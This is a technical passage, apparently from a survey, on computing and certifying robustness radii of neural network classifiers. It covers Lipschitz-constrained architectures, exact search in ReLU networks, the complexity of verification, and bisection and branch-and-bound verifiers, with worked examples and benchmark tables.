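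The formula gives an orthogonal matrix directly, whereas some other methods approximate one iteratively. Lai and colleagues found that one of these methods, starting from a common random initialization, had not produced an orthogonal layer after 50 iterations. A certificate that assumes orthogonality would be invalid for a network with such a layer.

ReLU activations between the linear layers are 1-Lipschitz but flat for negative inputs, so they lose part of the gradient. MaxMin sorts its inputs in pairs, turning (3, 5) into (5, 3), which preserves the gradient's length. Taking absolute values also preserves it.

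In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the third approach to orthogonality and avoid convolutions. They show that a small filter on a single channel, applied with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best. Without any shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

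Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. Lipschitz versions exist, but according to the tutorial, no known transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Networks built this way give certified lower bounds on the radius. The bound can be smaller than the exact radius, because the margin may not fall at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary, even if each layer preserves lengths.

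### Training towards the signed distance

*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) defines signed distance classifiers, which in theory output the exact distance to the boundary, and approximates one with a network whose gradient has length 1. By the chain rule, square orthogonal layers, norm-preserving activations and a final weight vector of length 1 are enough to give a score such a gradient almost everywhere. The network's output never exceeds the true distance, so it is a certified lower bound.

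Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the training objective to push the score towards the signed distance. Their task is to recognize anomalies after training on normal examples only. They generate artificial anomalies, give normal examples the label y = 1 and anomalies y = −1, and train a 1-Lipschitz network f to minimize

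λ max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x),

where λ and m are positive constants. The second term rewards pushing the scores of the two groups apart, as far as the Lipschitz limit allows. The first adds a penalty for any example on the wrong side of the boundary or with a score within m of it.

Béthune and colleagues prove that the best 1-Lipschitz function for this objective equals the signed distance to the edge of the normal data, apart from a shift of m. The theorem requires the artificial anomalies to fill the rest of the space except for a narrow gap. To place more of these anomalies where they matter, the algorithm moves random points towards the current boundary, much as DeepFool does.

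A trained network only approximates this ideal function, so the size of its score is again a certified lower bound on the distance to its own boundary. Béthune and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a normal example scores higher than an anomaly, which is 50% for random guessing. On MNIST, the average was 95.5% without an attack and at least 78.4% under any l2 perturbation of size 36/255. On CIFAR-10, it was only 57.4% without an attack. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, it barely exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues take this as a sign that Euclidean distance between pixels is not very meaningful for such images.

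### Neurons that measure l-infinity distance

An l2 certificate translates poorly to l-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 36/(255·√3072), or about 0.65/255. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, designed a network for l-infinity perturbations instead. Each neuron computes

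u(x) = ‖x − w‖_∞ + b,

the distance from its input to a stored vector w, plus a constant b. It needs no separate activation function because it is already nonlinear.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by s in l-infinity changes each neuron's output by at most s. A layer's change in l-infinity is the largest change in any of its neurons, so it is also at most s. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in l-infinity, and half the margin is a certified lower bound on the radius. The same design fails with l2 distances, because if each of 100 neurons changes by s, the layer's output changes by 10s in l2.

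These networks are hard to train because the gradient of an l-infinity distance depends on only one coordinate. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the gradients during training and added a small conventional network on top, so half the margin alone no longer certifies the whole model. The combined model reached a certified accuracy of 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, meaning that it classified this share of the test images correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Lai and colleagues found that their BRONet, built from l2 block reflector layers, kept only 21.0% accuracy under an l-infinity attack of the same size.

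### Networks with a convex score

The first-order estimate does not always bound the radius. *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (Anderson, 2024) obtains a valid bound for one of two classes by making the score convex. The network computes features φ(x), applies a convex function g to them, and predicts the protected class when the result is positive.

A differentiable convex function never lies below its tangent plane. As long as the tangent plane at φ(x) is positive, g must be positive too, so the class stays the same. The tangent plane is linear, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the distance at which it reaches zero. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, dividing this distance by L gives a bound for the original input:

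r(x) ≥ g(φ(x)) / (L ‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q).

The score t² − 1 is convex, and its first-order estimate of the radius is 0.75 at both t = 2 and t = 0.5. This is a valid lower bound at t = 2, in the positive class, but too large at t = 0.5, in the negative class. The guarantee covers only the positive class because a convex score never falls below its tangent. A positive score therefore reaches zero no sooner than its tangent does, but a negative score can reach zero sooner.

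One-sided protection suits problems such as malware detection, where an attacker wants to disguise malware as harmless software and has little reason to do the reverse. Anderson tested the method on images of malware files and on pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes. The bound also uses the gradient at the input, so g does not need a small Lipschitz constant everywhere.

If φ leaves the input unchanged, the inputs outside the protected class form a convex set. Finding the nearest one is then a convex optimization problem, so the exact radius for the protected class can be computed, though with more computation. However, a convex score on the raw input is quite restrictive. For example, it cannot protect a class whose inputs are surrounded by the other class. Anderson's feature map appends the absolute value of each coordinate to the input, which allows some such arrangements, but finding the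 nearest input is then no longer a convex problem in general.

### Accuracy and model size in 2025 and 2026

The table compares BRONet with LipNeXt, using results from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. All radii are measured in l2. A radius of 36/255 is small, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
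|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
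| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

On CIFAR-10, much of the improvement comes from training on extra images from a generative model. Without these images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues cites a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains from data alone will require ever larger datasets.

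On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, these networks still have much lower clean accuracy than conventional ones. ResNet-50, a conventional network from 2015 with far fewer parameters, classifies about 76% of the images correctly, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy further. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for an l2 radius of 1, its clean accuracy was 41.0% and its certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%. LiResNet, an earlier network whose training penalizes a large estimated Lipschitz constant instead of fixing the constant in advance, reached 18.8% and 14.2% on the same measures.

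Once L is fixed, only larger margins can increase the certified radius, and training cannot enlarge them indefinitely. Lai and colleagues tried a training objective that rewards larger margins, but no training example reached a margin above 2. The objective they proposed gives less weight to examples whose margins are already large, leaving more of the network's capacity for the others. It raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, from 0.258 to 0.284.

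A smaller BRONet for CIFAR-10 was also evaluated with both certificates and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The true share of images that the network classifies robustly lies between the two results.

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The gap widens from 6 to 22 percentage points. The certificate at 36/255 covers almost the same share of images as survive the attack at 72/255, so for images near this point in the ranking, the certified radius is about half the size of the smallest successful attack. This compares distributions, not individual images, and it doesn't separate the effect of loose certificates from that of attacks that missed a smaller perturbation.

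### Which model the radius describes

A certificate for LipNeXt doesn't bound the radius of an existing ResNet, because the two networks have different decision boundaries. Training a 1-Lipschitz copy of the ResNet doesn't solve this, because the copy's certificate applies to the ResNet only if both networks assign the same class to every input within the certified distance. Proving that would amount to proving the ResNet's own robustness.

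*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for any two-class classifier, under a mild technical condition, some 1-Lipschitz score makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Even a perfectly accurate classifier has such a score, so the Lipschitz limit alone does not force the loss of accuracy seen in current networks.

But the proof uses the signed distance function as the score, and constructing it for an existing network would require knowing the network's radius at every input. The theorem also doesn't guarantee large margins, because if the original classifier has tiny radii, so does its 1-Lipschitz equivalent.

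The objection therefore matters most when auditing a network that someone has already trained, and much less when choosing which network to deploy, because the certificate then describes the network that will be used. That choice is between a more accurate network whose radius takes a lot of computation to find and a less accurate one that gives a lower bound on the radius with every prediction.

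## Exact search in ReLU networks

Computing the exact radius of an ordinary ReLU network requires a search. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input t. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off units form a polyhedron, because each unit contributes one linear inequality, t ≥ 0 or t ≤ 0. These polyhedra, called linear regions, together cover the input space.

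Finding the nearest point in a region where a rival class ties with the predicted class means minimizing a distance under linear constraints. This is a linear or convex quadratic program, depending on the norm, as with nearest-neighbour cells, and is quick to solve. The radius is the smallest of these distances over all regions and rivals.

Exact search is difficult because a network can have so many regions. With two inputs, the units of a single hidden layer split the plane along straight lines, and 100 lines make at most 5,051 regions. With 784 inputs, as for an MNIST image, 100 units can make 2^100 regions, or about 10^30.

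### A network with one input

Suppose a network with one input and two hidden units has the margin

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1),

and we want the radius at x = 0.5, where the margin is 1.5. The margin has three linear pieces:

- for x ≤ 0, both units are off and m(x) = 1;
- for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, only the unit ReLU(x) is on and m(x) = 1 + x;
- for x ≥ 1, both units are on and m(x) = 3 − x.

No input turns on ReLU(x − 1) alone, since that would require x to be at most 0 and at least 1.

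The constant piece is never zero. The formula 1 + x is zero at x = −1, but it applies only between 0 and 1. The formula 3 − x applies at its zero, x = 3, so this is the only boundary point and the radius is 2.5.

At x = 0.5 the margin is 1.5 and its slope is 1, so the first-order estimate of the radius is 1.5/1 = 1.5. Because the margin increases to the right, the estimate places the boundary to the left, at x = −1. This is the wrong direction, since the margin is still 1 at x = −1 and stays at 1 for all smaller x.

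### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program can cover all the regions at once, with a variable for each unit that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose a unit has input t and output y, and we know bounds l and u with l ≤ t ≤ u. Tjeng and colleagues encode the unit with one binary variable a and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and t cannot be positive. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ t, so y = t and t cannot be negative. The remaining upper limit on y has no effect in either case, because t lies between l and u.

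To find the l-infinity distance from x to a rival class j, one minimizes a variable e over all perturbed inputs z, subject to these constraints:

- every coordinate satisfies −e ≤ z_i − x_i ≤ e, and z_i stays in its allowed range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel;
- every unit's input t is the correct weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and its output y satisfies the four inequalities;
- the rival at least ties with the predicted class c, so f_j(z) ≥ f_c(z).

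For l1, each coordinate has its own e_i, and the objective is their sum. For l2, the objective is the sum of the squared changes, which requires a solver that handles quadratic objectives.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, solve one such program for each rival class and take the smallest optimum. They use the resulting radii to test verifiers. At a distance just below the exact radius, the correct answer is "robust", but a verifier has little room for error. Tjeng and colleagues instead use extra binary variables to encode which class has the highest score, so a single program covers every rival class.

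### Why the bounds matter

Solvers begin by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, whose optimum is a lower bound on the true distance. If some a is fractional in the solution, the solver splits the problem into one case with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and repeats. It discards a case if its lower bound is at least the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. With k binary variables there can be up to 2^k cases, so the lower bounds must be tight enough to discard most of them early.

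The quality of those lower bounds depends on l and u. When a can be fractional, the four inequalities allow y to be as large as u(t − l)/(u − l). At t = 0, where the true output is 0, this limit is 0.5 if l = −1 and u = 1, but 5 if l = −10 and u = 10.

In the one-input network, inputs within distance 0.5 of x = 0.5 stay between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(x − 1) is always off. Neither unit needs a binary variable, and the margin is exactly 1 + x. Within distance 1, both units can switch, but the smallest margin in the relaxed problem is still 0.75, which proves that the class cannot change. Within distance 3, the relaxed problem allows a margin of −1 even at x = 0.5, where the true margin is 1.5.

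The solver then has to split on ReLU(x − 1). If it is off, the margin is at least 1, so this case has no solution. If it is on, x is at least 1, the margin is at least 3 − x, and the nearest solution is x = 3. One split is enough to prove that the radius is 2.5.

The bounds must hold over the whole region that the solver searches. If they are valid only close to x, they may exclude the nearest adversarial example and make the computed radius too large. It is safe to derive them from the full range of allowed inputs, but it is better to run an attack first. If the attack succeeds at distance U, the radius is at most U, so the bounds only need to hold within distance U of x.

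The fastest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for each input to a unit separately. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a later unit has the input ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5. Each ReLU term can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5, and the unit could apparently switch on. But the two terms cannot both be 1 for the same x. Maximizing the unit's input with a linear program gives an upper bound of −0.5, which proves that the unit is always off.

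Linear programs take longer than interval arithmetic, so Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve a linear program only if a unit might still switch between active and inactive. They stop refining a unit's bounds once they know it cannot switch, because tighter bounds would not change the encoding.

They measured the effect of these choices on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units by checking whether each image was robust at an l-infinity distance of 0.1. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Computing the bounds over all possible images instead of only those within 0.1 raised the average to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, raised it to 77 minutes. A unit whose input lies between 1 and 3 then has the range −3 to 3, which no longer shows that the unit is always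 on.

### Network sizes and times

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to a chosen rival class for small MNIST networks, with two or three layers of 20 units. Their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the leading complete verifier of the time. In the l-infinity norm, the best lower bound certified by the faster incomplete methods was less than half the exact distance.

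Their results on larger networks are for the easier task of deciding whether the classification can change within one fixed distance. Repeating this test at different distances can also find the radius. The table shows averages per test image, with a 20-minute limit per solve. A unit counts as able to switch unless the bounds rule it out.

| Network and training | l-infinity distance | ReLU units | Units able to switch | Time | Images left undecided |
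|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | none |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.31% |

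The network with 500 units took 20 times as long as the one with 107,496 units. Certified training, which minimizes a proven bound on the worst-case error, left fewer than 2% of the larger network's units able to switch, compared with 60% in the smaller one. Solving time also depends on how many rival classes remain after the bounds are computed. The bounds alone ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine rival classes on the CIFAR-10 network, but none on the 500-unit network. For the first network in the table, the solver resolved over 95% of the images without splitting on any unit.

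These were records for a complete verifier in 2017 and 2018, and they depended on how the networks were trained. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 27% of test images correctly, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on an accurate network of the same size.

Removing small weights also made verification easier. In the 500-unit network, setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero cut the average time from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the pruned network is a different classifier.

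### Growing a ball through neighbouring regions

The regions also allow a geometric search. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, start from the region that contains x and work outwards. Their algorithm, GeoCert, relies on the fact that linear regions fit together without partial overlaps, so that two neighbours share a complete face. Crossing a face normally switches exactly one unit. GeoCert keeps a list of faces sorted by distance from x and proceeds as follows:

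1. Add every face of the starting region to the list, along with any piece of the decision boundary inside the region.
2. Remove the nearest item from the list.
3. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, return its distance as the radius.
4. Otherwise, cross the face. If the region on the other side is new, add its faces and any piece of the decision boundary inside it, then go back to step 2.

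This works because the straight line from x to the nearest boundary point crosses only faces that are no farther from x than that point. GeoCert therefore crosses all of those faces before it returns an answer.

If GeoCert stops early, the distance to the nearest item on the list is a certified lower bound, because a ball of that radius lies within the explored regions and contains no change of class. Any boundary piece on the list gives an upper bound. In the one-input network, the starting region has faces at 0 and 1, both 0.5 away, so the first lower bound is 0.5. Crossing the face at 0 leads to the constant piece, which has no boundary. Crossing the face at 1 adds the boundary point at 3, which is then the only item left, and the algorithm returns 2.5.

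A Lipschitz constant L for the margin improves the early bounds. From a face where the margin is g, the boundary is at least g/L away, so GeoCert can add g/L to the face's distance when it sorts the list. In the example, the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so L = 1. The face at 0, where the margin is 1, gets the value 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the face at 1, where the margin is 2, gets 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The first lower bound rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

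Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with the integer program on 1,000 images, using networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Both methods gave the same average radii.

| Hidden units | Norm | Average radius | GeoCert | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l-infinity | 0.175 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 70 | l2 | 1.414 | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 40 | l-infinity | 0.190 | 4.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 40 | l2 | 1.533 | 7.0 s | 4.5 s |

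The integer program was faster in every case, but GeoCert did better on a 60-unit network where neither method finished within five minutes. On five images, GeoCert's l2 lower bounds were between 1.36 and 2.50, while the integer program proved bounds of 1.0 or 2.0. The comparison favours GeoCert somewhat, because the integer program tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported a value such as 1.9.

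Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the search by using the order of the layers. The first layer's units divide the input space with hyperplanes, and each later layer subdivides the regions made by the previous layers. Their algorithm, LayerCert, explores the coarse regions first and subdivides a region only when it is the next closest to the input. If interval arithmetic shows that a coarse region contains no decision boundary, LayerCert discards it without subdividing it.

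Lim and colleagues prove that, apart from exact ties in distance, basic LayerCert never solves more convex programs than GeoCert when both sort by distance. Each of its programs also has no more constraints than the corresponding GeoCert program. They tested both methods on 12 networks with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. A version of LayerCert that discards regions or narrows the search in advance was always the fastest. On the network with three layers of 50 units, every method exceeded the 30-minute limit on at least one image. The tests did not include integer programming.

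### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the proof as a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem used earlier for tree ensembles. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) presents a newer construction that is short enough to give in full.

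Each true-or-false variable p becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not p" has the value 1 − p. Each clause has three terms with values v1, v2 and v3, and contributes

(2/3)·[ReLU(v1 − 1/2) + ReLU(v2 − 1/2) + ReLU(v3 − 1/2)] − ReLU((v1 + v2 + v3)/3 − 1/3)

to the network's output. If k of the three terms are true and k is at least 1, the contribution is k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3. If none is true, it is 0. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs never give a higher output than rounding each input to 0 or 1. For a formula with 30 clauses, the highest possible output is therefore 10 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most 29/3 ≈ 9.67 if none does.

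To turn this into a question about the radius, let the network predict class B when the output exceeds 9.8 and class A otherwise. If every input is 0.5, the output is −5 and the class is A. The inputs within l-infinity distance 0.5 of this point are exactly those with all values between 0 and 1. The radius is therefore less than 0.5 if the formula has a satisfying assignment and more than 0.5 if it has none, so a fast method for computing the radius would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

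Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, in every lp norm. Their proof assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as in an image file. Deciding whether a classifier is robust within that distance is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that a classifier is not robust, because anyone can check it by running the network, but no known method of proving robustness always gives a proof that short. They also show that choosing parameters to make a network robust at even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Under a standard conjecture, this problem would remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly.

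Under a standard complexity assumption, Soltanalian shows that adding a little noise to the weights is not a general remedy for hard cases, so their difficulty does not always come from delicate coincidences among the weights. The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^(−11) to every parameter of a network, limits the results to between −2 and 2, and rounds them. If a sound and complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time on every network treated this way, randomized algorithms could solve all NP problems efficiently, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

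The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The resulting difference in the network's output and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level the difference is larger. The theorem concerns the worst choice of starting network and does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

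Even approximating the radius to within a factor of about ln n is NP-hard, according to a theorem by Weng and colleagues that Lim and colleagues cite. Jordan and colleagues note that the theorem concerns the l1 norm. Fast methods can give close bounds for particular networks, but unless P = NP, none can guarantee a small ratio between its upper and lower bounds for all networks.

### Small dimensions and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

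When a network has few inputs and few layers, one can list all its regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists them layer by layer and then solves a linear program in each. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n units per layer, the running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. This is polynomial when d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent grows with both.

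Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a deep ReLU network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input. Even a small network with one input can have many linear pieces. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself doubles the number of linear pieces, so 30 copies, with 60 units in all, produce about a billion. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a version of verification with a built-in tolerance is NP-hard even for ReLU networks of width 4, and extends the result to common smooth activations at width 6.

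Froese and colleagues also argued that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. For a fixed number of layers, they derived a lower bound of n^(Ω(d)) on the running time, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

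The refutation removes the support for this lower bound but does not show that a faster algorithm exists. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that results that followed from the hypothesis may still be true. One of his examples is the lower bound for finding cliques in graphs, the problem Froese and colleagues use in their proof.

NP-hardness does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also prove W[1]-hardness in the input dimension d without assuming the hypothesis. Unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, no algorithm can therefore run in time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of the problem size, for any function f. The hypothesis implies that the two classes differ, but they could still differ if it is false.

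The new algorithm will not speed up verifiers in practice. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proven running time runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Binarized networks

Binarized networks replace max(0, t) with the sign of t, so every hidden unit outputs −1 or 1. They run efficiently on small devices, but verifying them is still hard in general. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that deciding whether such a network ever outputs a given class is NP-complete. The proof encodes a Boolean formula in the network. For a clause with three terms, each −1 or 1, the unit sign(v1 + v2 + v3 + 2) outputs −1 only if all three terms are −1.

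In an occlusion attack, the attacker covers a rectangle of the image. Deciding whether this can change the class is still NP-complete if the attacker can choose the colour of each covered pixel separately, but it takes polynomial time if all the covered pixels must have the same colour.

If the rectangle has a single colour, the attacker chooses only one number for each position. The input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of that number, so each unit switches at most once as the colour changes. Later layers receive only −1s and 1s, which stay constant between those switches, so the network's output does too. A first layer of N units therefore divides the colours into at most N + 1 intervals, and testing one colour from each is enough. For a 5 × 5 square on an MNIST image and a first layer of 100 units, there are 576 positions and at most 101 intervals for each, so an exact answer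 takes at most 58,176 runs of the network, regardless of how many layers follow.

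## Enclosing the radius with repeated verification

The methods in the previous section search for the nearest boundary point directly. Most verifiers test only one distance ε per query, so finding the radius with them takes a series of queries.

### Bisection

The search starts from an interval that contains the radius. The lower end can be 0, and the upper end can be the size of any successful attack. Each step tests a distance ε inside the interval, usually the midpoint.

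- A proof that the class stays constant raises the lower bound to ε.
- A counterexample lowers the upper bound to its own distance from the input, which may be less than ε.
- A timeout changes neither bound.

Each answered query at the midpoint at least halves the interval. Narrowing the interval from width w to δ therefore takes at most log₂(w/δ) answered queries, rounded up. For an interval of width 1, that is at most ten queries to reach a width of 0.001 and at most twenty to reach 0.000001.

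The one-input network from the previous section has margin m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) and a radius of 2.5 at x = 0.5. Its margin at x = 3.5 is −0.5, so the search for the radius can start with the interval from 0 to 3. The verifier proves robustness at radii 1.5 and 2.25, finds a negative margin at x = 3.125 when checking radius 2.625, and proves robustness at 2.4375. After these four queries, the radius must lie between 2.4375 and 2.625. If the third query had returned x = 3.05 instead, the upper bound would have dropped to 2.55, the distance from x = 0.5 to that point.

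When a query at the midpoint times out, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, try distances closer to the ends of the interval. For example, if the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.06 and the query at 0.04 times out, they try 0.03, then 0.05 if that also times out, and then distances even closer to the ends. The search stops when the interval is narrow enough or the total time runs out. If time runs out first, the final interval is wider than requested, but both of its ends are still valid bounds.

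One can also test k distances in parallel, as Bosman, Berger and colleagues do with k-binary search in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. A proof at one distance settles the queries at smaller distances, and a counterexample settles those at larger distances, so the program can cancel them and start new ones. With three equally spaced distances, a full round of answers cuts the interval to a quarter of its length, so five rounds shrink it a thousandfold.

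Some verifiers can minimize the distance without bisection. Strong and colleagues adapted the verifier Marabou to do this. Bosman and colleagues note that the adapted version solves more cases on some benchmarks, but they chose bisection because it works with any verifier, including ones that support other kinds of layers.

### Bounding the margin

Many verifiers begin a query with an attack. A common choice is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps to reduce the margin and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. If the attack changes the class, the query ends. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a proof.

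The proof usually starts with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for the values inside the network, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. For the one-input network and a distance ε of at least 0.5, x lies between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. ReLU(x) is therefore at least 0, and ReLU(x − 1) is at most ε − 0.5. Combining these two worst cases gives

m(x) ≥ 1 + 0 − 2(ε − 0.5) = 2 − 2ε.

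This is positive only for ε below 1, so intervals certify a radius of 1.0, although the exact radius is 2.5. The gap arises because the two worst cases need different values of x.

Linear bounds avoid part of this loss by keeping track of how each value depends on the input. Suppose a unit's input t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so the unit can switch. Its output then lies between two lines:

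αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This is a linear relaxation of the unit. Working backwards from the margin, the verifier replaces each unit by its lower line if the unit's output has a positive coefficient and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this for each layer until it has a linear function of the input, a·z + b, that never exceeds the margin. The smallest value of this function within distance ε of x is a·x + b − ε‖a‖_q, with the same dual norm as in the formula for linear classifiers.

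At ε = 1, the input to the second unit of the example lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.25x + 0.125. With α = 0.5, the lower line of the first unit is 0.5x. The margin is therefore at least

1 + 0.5x − 2(0.25x + 0.125) = 0.75,

while intervals give a lower bound of 0 at the same distance.

The radius that the linear bounds certify depends on α. With α = 0, they certify 1.0 on this network, no better than intervals. With α = 1 they certify 1.5, and with the best α for each distance they certify 1 + √3/2 ≈ 1.87. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time.

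### Branch and bound

No choice of α certifies more than 1.87 here, because the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is too far above the true output. Splitting on that unit removes the problem, as it did in the integer program, because the margin is then at least 1 if the unit is off and at least 3 − x if it is on.

Since x is at most 0.5 + ε, both bounds are positive for every ε below 2.5, so a single split closes the gap. This requires the linear form. When the unit is on, 1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 + ε, and plain intervals take the worst cases of ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) separately. The resulting bound, 3 − 2ε, is positive only for ε below 1.5.

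| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, best α | 1.87 |
| Intervals after one split | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 2.5 |

In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it finds a counterexample or has ruled out every case. This is the same branch-and-bound search that solvers use for integer programs, but with bound propagation instead of a linear program in each case. The bounds can be looser, but a graphics processor can compute them for many cases at once. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination. α,β-CROWN adds multipliers (the β in its name) that bring the conditions from earlier splits into the bounds. It also adds inequalities that rule out some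 impossible combinations of unit states. For smaller networks, it can still use an integer program with the tighter bounds.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the units. In the example, proving robustness up to a distance of 2 means covering every x from −1.5 to 2.5. Cutting this range at 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.25 gives five pieces, and plain intervals prove a positive margin on each. This works well when the network has few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would give 2^784 pieces.

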